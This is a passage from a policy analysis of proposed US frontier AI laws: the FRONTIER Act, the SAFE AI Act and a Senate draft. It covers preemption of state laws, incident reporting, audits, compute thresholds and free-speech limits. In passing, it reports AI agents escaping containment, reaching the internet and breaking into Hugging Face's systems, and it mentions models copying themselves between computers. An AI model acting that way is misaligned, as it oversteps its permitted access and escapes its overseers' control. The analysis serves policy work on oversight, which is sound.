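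The preemption clause is broader than the duties that would replace the state laws. The federal duties apply above 10^26 operations, but the clause refers to "an AI model" of any size. A state therefore couldn't require safety frameworks for a dangerous model below the threshold, even though federal law wouldn't require them either. The clause on incident reporting also mentions the "material failure of a safety mitigation" without limiting such failures to catastrophes. This wording supports Carson's worry that courts might apply the clause to laws on ordinary harms to patients and consumers.

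Timing is another problem. The bill gives no later start date for preemption, so it would apply as soon as the president signed. If that happened on January 1, 2027, the federal duties would arrive in stages:

| Date | What would begin |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | Preemption and transparency reports |
| June 30, 2027 | Deadline for creating the channel for incident reports |
| January 1, 2028 | Frameworks, compliance audits and registration |
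| One year after the first licence | Assessments by IVOs |

If agents broke into another company in February 2027, the states could no longer demand a report, and the federal channel might not exist yet. Only the 24-hour rule on imminent danger would apply. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which otherwise supports the bill, wants state laws to remain in force until their federal replacements are ready. This would solve the problem with little extra work for companies, which are already preparing to comply with those laws.

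Preemption would also be permanent, although the June draft had limited it to three years. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, warns that preemption might outlast the federal duties, because nothing in the text would end it if a court struck down the transparency sections. According to the commentary, one extra sentence in the bill would fix this.

The later version dropped the June draft's whistleblower protections. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) had listed protection from retaliation among the draft's main requirements. California's protections would arguably survive, because they fall outside the three subjects on which the bill would displace state law, but an employee in a state without such a law would gain no such protection from the bill.

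### How Congress could strengthen the bill

Congress could address several of these weaknesses by amending the bill. Possible changes include:

- **Near misses.** Developers would report them as well as completed incidents. This could have covered the OpenAI agent that reached the internet in May, whether or not the company had lost control of it.
- **Incidents a developer should have known of.** A company could no longer avoid a report by failing to look.
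- **Assignment of evaluators.** The government, instead of the company, would decide who assesses each developer. An evaluator would then have no reason to please a client in the hope of being hired again.
- **Corrective orders.** Officials could require a company to fix a problem without first having to find that a catastrophe was imminent.
- **Stronger state laws.** States could keep rules that went further than the federal ones, which would turn the federal rules into a minimum.

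Assigning evaluators to companies would improve the evidence most, though evaluators could still become too close to the companies if they stayed for years or hoped to work for them later. Keeping stronger state laws would deny the industry much of what it wanted from the bill. The bill the sponsors introduced in July includes none of these changes.

### The SAFE AI Act and the Senate draft

Two other proposals differ mainly in their effect on state laws. On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan bill with safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. Maloy said it would have outsiders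 check companies' work. The sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text.

In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz have been negotiating with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would create a "duty of care" requiring developers of the most capable models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in court. Unlike the SAFE AI Act, the draft would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarizing Reuters reporting).

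A duty of care concerns how a company behaves, so a developer could file every report on time and still breach it. It also leaves much for courts or regulators to decide, such as how much testing is enough. The negotiators had not agreed on who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted any deal to require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models.

### One national rule or several

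President Trump has called for "one Federal Standard" in place of a "patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes", as Jung (2026) recalls in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. The patchwork for frontier models so far consists of three similar laws, but a developer would still have to report the same incident to several offices on different schedules. A federal office could receive one report, compare it with classified information, and warn other companies, which small state offices would struggle to do.

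A national rule could also be stronger. California's safety framework doesn't protect an employee at an AI company in a state with no frontier law, but a federal framework would bind developers everywhere. The FRONTIER Act would already cover thefts and escapes that SB 53 misses. Bullock wrote in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the June draft's preemption made it harmful on balance, but later called the July bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

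Opponents doubt that Congress would keep such a rule up to date. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project complained that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. California passed its law in 2025, discovered a large gap in August 2026, and had draft bills to close it by December. If Congress had displaced that law and made a similar mistake, only Congress could have corrected it.

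The companies are divided too. 高 reports that OpenAI wants federal rules to replace state laws, preferably after several states have adopted similar ones that Congress can copy. Anthropic favours compulsory testing and giving the government power to block dangerous models, but opposes overriding state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong. Google has proposed an industry-backed body under federal supervision to verify voluntary audits.

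The case for a single rule is strongest for incident reports, where duplication adds work but little information. It is weaker for audits and frameworks, because the federal versions don't exist yet and the IVOs may take years to appear. Ending each state duty only when the matching federal duty takes effect would preserve most of the benefits of a national system without a period in which neither applies.

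None of the three proposals is close to becoming law. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce Committee and other committees on July 23, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending there. The SAFE AI Act exists only as an outline, and the Senate negotiators had published no text when Reuters described their draft in September. If the House and Senate don't pass the FRONTIER Act before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

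## Arguments for and against placing these duties on builders

Lawmakers could place duties for dangerous AI on several kinds of company. California's vetoed SB 1047 covered developers, auditors and companies that rent out computing power, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of frontier AI rules. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover only developers. Supporters of covering only developers make five main arguments, but not every argument supports all three duties of reporting, testing and documentation.

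### Why developers?

The most common argument is about information. Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* both make a version of it:

1. A developer knows things about its model that outsiders don't, such as what its tests found.
2. Outsiders need some of this information to protect themselves.
3. The developer has commercial reasons to keep it private.
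4. The law should therefore require the developer to disclose it.

Good evidence supports the third premise. The California working group cites a 2024 index in which major developers scored an average of 31% for openness about how they reduce risks. It also notes that tobacco companies confirmed the dangers of smoking in their own research while paying for public statements that stressed doubt. The group doesn't accuse AI companies of the same motives. Some commenters objected, correctly, that AI companies publish safety reports voluntarily, but the companies also choose what to leave out, as OpenAI did in its first account of the Hugging Face break-in.

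Developers don't always know what their models can do, which weakens the argument that they should bear these duties because they do know. That argument supports a duty to share test results, but it is not a reason to make a company run the tests.

The second argument for these duties concerns harm to third parties. Most victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease would have no contract with the developer. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) treats evaluation as a public good, meaning everyone benefits whether or not they pay. Companies tend to spend too little on such goods.

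Suppose a $5 million testing programme would reduce the chance of a $1 billion disaster by one percentage point. The expected saving is $10 million, so the tests are worth running. But if lawsuits and lost sales would cost the developer only a fifth of the damage, its own expected saving is $2 million, and it has a financial reason to skip the tests.

One alternative is to make developers pay for all the harm they cause. That would give them the right incentive in theory, but a disaster could cost more than the company owns, and victims might struggle to prove which model was involved. Lawsuits and prosecutions also come only after the harm is done. In 1988, a graduate student's self-copying program infected 5–10% of the computers on the internet within a day. A court convicted him, but the weaknesses he had exploited remained.

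The third argument is that one duty on a developer can protect many products. Recital 101 of the EU's AI Act gives this as a reason for requiring documentation. If 18,000 companies each spent ten hours running the same safeguard test on the same model, they would spend 180,000 hours on work the developer could do once. Customers still have to test their own products, though, because a model that is safe in a translation app may be dangerous in software that controls a chemical plant.

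The other two arguments are that early warning gives governments time to prepare and that, over the longer term, reports help them write better laws. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes disclosure as information infrastructure for future policy. The same reasoning underlies California's "trust but verify" approach. Even the free-market Reason Foundation accepts the argument, provided officials analyse what they receive. Its commentary on SB 53, *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, praises the law for basing rules on demonstrated risks.

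### Coordinated disclosure of dangerous capabilities

O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) interviewed 66 experts from government, industry, civil society and universities, and set out the most detailed plan for early warning in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*. They borrowed the idea from cybersecurity, where a researcher who finds a software flaw usually tells the people who can fix it before telling the public.

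Their plan has three roles. "Finders" discover a dangerous ability and may be developers, outside evaluators or independent researchers. A "coordinator", ideally a government office, sorts the reports. "Defenders" are the agencies and companies that can do something about the danger. For example:

1. A developer finds that its unreleased model can break into the software that runs water pumps.
2. It reports this confidentially to the coordinator, which judges the report serious and convenes the agencies responsible for water and cybersecurity.
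3. The agencies check whether other models have the same ability.
4. The developer lets security specialists use the model to find the flaws, and the software's makers fix them.
5. The developer releases the model once the fixes are in place.

In response to a biological danger, officials might ask DNA synthesis companies to improve their screening. Cloud computing companies could refuse to run a model that is copying itself from one computer to another.

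The plan works only if defenders have a head start. O'Brien and colleagues specify that attackers must either be unaware of the ability or lack access to a model that has it. If the danger is loss of control, the developer's security must also be good enough to contain the model. These conditions are hard to meet, because a developer that publishes its weights gives defenders no time after release, and secrecy helps little once a rival offers the same ability. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems before anyone at OpenAI could have sent a useful warning.

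The plan would still have been useful in late May, when an OpenAI team first saw agents reach the internet. President Trump's June order created a federal clearinghouse that is similar in form, but it handles software flaws, not dangerous abilities in models. Nobody has the job of receiving reports of such abilities and passing them to the right agencies.

Vague definitions would be a problem for any coordinator, and many of the experts wanted dangerous capabilities defined more precisely. Without a precise definition, companies afraid of penalties may report everything, while others may report nothing because they aren't sure the law protects them.

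### Which argument supports which duty

The best argument for requiring incident reports is that they give early warning. That is why deadlines are short and why a report is useful even before anyone knows what caused the incident. Helping lawmakers is a good secondary reason, but on its own it would justify only an annual summary.

The best reason to require test evidence is that models can harm third parties. This risk justifies making developers look for dangers they would prefer not to find. It also justifies having someone else check the results, since a developer can save money by running a weak test as well as by skipping one.

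For security documentation, the argument from many products is the most persuasive. Harm to outsiders matters less because the customer is the developer's business partner and can sometimes bargain for what it needs. Small customers rarely have that bargaining power, so they have the strongest case for a legal right to documents.

### What aviation and drug safety can teach

Supporters of reporting often point to aviation, which wasn't always safe. Industry leaders themselves pressed for the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they believed aviation could not reach its full commercial potential without federal action on safety standards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recounts this history and contrasts it with drug regulation. The United States required drugs to be approved before sale only after a medicine called sulfanilamide killed over 100 people in 1937.

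Aviation reporting works partly because it protects the people who report, as the NASA and FAA scheme does for American pilots. The EU's aviation rules make reporting mandatory, offer similar protection and require names to be removed, according to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026).

Aviation also has independent investigators, who can recover the wreckage and question the crew. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that AI incident databases have no equivalent. One of the largest, the AI Incident Database, covers cases ranging from patrol robots that drove away homeless people to a helpline chatbot that gave dieting advice to people with eating disorders. Volunteers can collect these cases because they are public, but they can't document an escape that happens inside a company's test environment.

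*Beyond Training* (2026) discusses a proposal to bring two features of aviation safety into the EU's AI rules: separating reports from liability and creating an independent investigator. The independent investigator would transfer well. Separating reports from liability is harder, because aviation mostly protects individual employees, while an AI law would protect the company that made the decisions. Fully protecting a pilot who admits to misreading an instrument does the public little harm, but giving the same protection to a developer that ignored its own warnings would remove much of the reason to heed them.

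Drug safety shows that a reporting system can be useful despite poor compliance. Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of adverse drug reactions went unreported. If a drug harms 100,000 patients and 6% of cases are reported, the regulator still receives 6,000 reports, enough to notice a pattern. Doctors and patients can also report directly, so the regulator doesn't depend on the manufacturer.

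Serious AI incidents are too rare for a law to work with compliance as low as it is in drug reporting. If there were ten incidents in a year and each had an independent 6% chance of being reported, the chance that officials would hear of none would be 0.94^10, or about 54%. Often only the developer would know enough to report. A law on AI incidents therefore needs much better compliance, which is a reason to add whistleblower protection and inspections.

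The other big difference is that AI models are harder to measure than drugs or aircraft. A clinical trial can count deaths, and an airworthiness standard can specify how much weight a wing must bear. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* notes that researchers still disagree about what an AI evaluation should measure. Models also change so fast that a test can be out of date within months.

### Should training compute decide who is covered?

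The main evidence that compute thresholds miss strong models is that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter backslashN (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that many used "considerably less" and notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Counting later stages of training, as SB 53 does, therefore wouldn't bring these models above the threshold.

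Anthropic seems to have expected larger training runs. In early 2025, the company told the academic Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was trained with fewer than 10^26 floating-point operations and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger. Willison, a software developer and blogger, reproduced the remark. Better algorithms then produced much of the improvement that people had expected from more computation.

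A fixed threshold also becomes less accurate over time. The Reason Foundation cites evidence that algorithmic efficiency has historically doubled every 16 months. At that rate, developers need a tenth of the computation for the same result after about four and a half years, so a model trained with 10^25 operations in early 2030 would match one trained with 10^26 when California passed its law. If AI speeds up research on algorithms, as Anthropic's Sam McCandlish expects, this will happen sooner.

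Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25 for large developers, according to IT之家. McCandlish acknowledged that this would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. He also said that relying on 10^26 alone had left the Hugging Face incident unregulated. That explanation is incomplete, because under California's law most incidents are reportable only if they cause death, injury or catastrophic damage. The break-in hurt nobody, so a threshold of 10^25 might not have made it reportable.

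The investor David Sacks objected in October that a bill drafted by Anthropic, with a threshold of 10^25 operations, would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). The concern is reasonable if compute is the only condition. At $2 per chip-hour, 10^25 operations cost about $11 million, which many start-ups can raise. Adding a condition on revenue or spending would exempt most of them.

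Compute is attractive mainly because a company knows it in advance. Each alternative has its own weakness:

| Trigger | When the company knows | Can outsiders check? | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | With data from the computing provider | Efficient models |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | During or after training | Yes, with access to the model | Abilities the tests fail to bring out |
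| Revenue or AI spending | Usually before training | From the company's accounts | Small firms with powerful models |
| Number of users | After release | Partly, but not for downloaded weights | Models in internal use |

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends using compute, if at all, as an easy-to-apply first filter to identify companies for closer examination. It warns against general measures of company size, such as headcount, because small firms can build influential models and large ones may only be experimenting with AI. A threshold based on spending on AI development would leave out large companies that are only experimenting, but could still miss small firms that build influential models.

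Another candidate is pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November that companies use it to set common limits on their models and not cross them until they could monitor AI well enough. Kaplan supports shared measures but points out that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, when a model may learn to use its knowledge for hacking.

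Different duties could use different triggers. A safety framework has to exist before training, so the company needs to know early that the law applies. Incident reports don't require that advance notice. If a model breaks into someone else's computers, its developer already knows that the model is dangerous, so there is little reason to make the reporting duty depend on how much computation went into it. A spending trigger could cover all of a large developer's models, and officials could add smaller developers when tests reveal dangerous abilities, much as the European Commission can.

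### Free speech

In the United States, the First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. Courts are most willing to uphold disclosure requirements that cover facts in commercial settings. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed Ohio to make lawyers who advertised "no recovery, no fee" terms disclose that losing clients might still owe court costs. The required disclosure was "purely factual and uncontroversial" and not too burdensome.

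The Court refused to apply this lenient standard in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), which concerned notices about state-funded abortion that California required in pregnancy centres. Two later decisions of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, are closer to AI laws:

- In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the court blocked a duty on online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content. The state argued that the assessments were confidential, but the court held that the First Amendment still applied.
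- In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), it ruled against a duty on social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation.

Under these decisions, a requirement to report only an incident's date and what happened is fairly safe from legal challenge. So is a requirement to provide customer documentation, which describes a commercial product. A requirement to assess catastrophic risk is easier to challenge, because it makes the developer give an opinion on a disputed subject.

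California could reply that both Ninth Circuit cases concerned companies' views on other people's lawful speech, whereas SB 53 concerns weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It could add that preventing mass deaths is about as strong an interest as a government can have. Both are good replies, but a court could still strike down parts of the law.

Legislators can reduce the legal risk by asking companies for test methods, scores and actions instead of opinions. But some of the most useful information is a judgement, such as why a company thinks the remaining risk from its model is acceptable. Leaving out these judgements would make the law easier to defend in court, but it would also make the reports less informative.

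### Trade secrets and help for attackers

Companies also worry that their reports could reveal trade secrets to competitors. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may owe compensation if it publishes data after promising to keep them confidential. In 2002, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish tobacco companies' ingredient lists. A legislature therefore has to decide, before companies submit their reports, which parts will become public.

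*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* replies that publishing what competitors already know does a company little harm, and that the government can receive the rest in confidence. Companies' views of what must stay secret can also change. McCandlish said that revealing Anthropic's training compute hurt the company competitively, but that the issue had become too important to keep quiet.

Developers' fear that their confidential information will be exposed can still weaken a reporting system. *Beyond Predictable Paths* cites the Biological Weapons Convention, where concern about intellectual property contributed to under-reporting. Governments can address this fear only by protecting the data well, and a breach at one agency could make every developer less candid.

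The danger from attackers is greatest when a report contains a working method. The obvious solution is tiered disclosure, as described for customer documents, but rival developers sometimes need to see the method too. A jailbreak that works on one model often works on others, so a company that keeps its discovery to itself may leave other developers' models exposed.

### Costs for small firms and open-weight developers

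Few public figures exist on the cost of these duties. The Commerce Department's 2024 estimate works out to about 333 hours a year for each of 15 companies. At an assumed $150 an hour, that is about $50,000, or 0.04% of the $112 million needed to train a model with 10^26 operations. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, it would be about 0.4% of the $11 million cost. Even 0.4% is unlikely to stop a company from building a model.

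These figures cover only answering questions. Outside audits, human uplift studies and round-the-clock monitoring cost far more, and a small company can't spread those costs across many products. It makes sense to limit those duties to developers that spend heavily on AI, as the FRONTIER Act does, and to require simple incident reports from the rest.

These duties also cost governments money. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites an estimate of billions of dollars over ten years for a US programme of compulsory cyber-incident reporting, though it projects much larger benefits. An AI reporting programme would cover far fewer companies.

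Open-weight developers can't see how people use a model on their own machines, so they couldn't fulfil a duty to detect misuse. But they can test the model before they publish it, at about the same cost as other developers, so an exemption from monitoring is easier to defend than an exemption from testing. Websites that host models for download could supply some of the missing information by publishing download counts.

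### When paperwork replaces safety

The objection with the most evidence is that companies may produce documents without becoming safer. The Reason Foundation worries that SB 53's quarterly summaries will become a formality, because companies must file them even when nothing has changed. Other critics speak of "transparency washing", in which disclosure replaces real improvement.

Reporting duties can be hard to enforce when companies decide for themselves whether they are covered. New York City requires employers who use automated hiring tools to publish bias audits, but lets them decide whether their software counts. Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have used a covered tool, but outsiders couldn't tell. California's SB 53 has a similar weakness, because developers calculate the training compute that determines whether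 they are covered. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), expects enforcement to depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

A reporting system can also fail because it receives too many reports. O'Brien and colleagues cite the CyberTipline, the US channel for reports of child sexual abuse material, as an example of how the volume of reports can overwhelm the people who have to act on them.

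An accurate disclosure can also be too weak to matter. The first US cigarette warning, in 1966, was a single line saying that smoking "may be hazardous". Tobacco companies had lobbied for that wording over stronger warnings, and federal law then overrode tougher state measures. If the FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements turn out to be vague, its preemption clause could similarly replace stronger state rules with weaker federal ones.

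These cases support designing the duties better more than they support having none. New York's law might have worked better if a city official had been able to check which employers used the software. The CyberTipline's problems suggest that officials should define reportable events narrowly at first and widen the definition as they learn, which the California working group also recommends. Developers also have reason to want reports that officials can use. The Reason Foundation, which prefers light regulation, warns that if filings become routine checklists, legislators may turn to "heavier tools".
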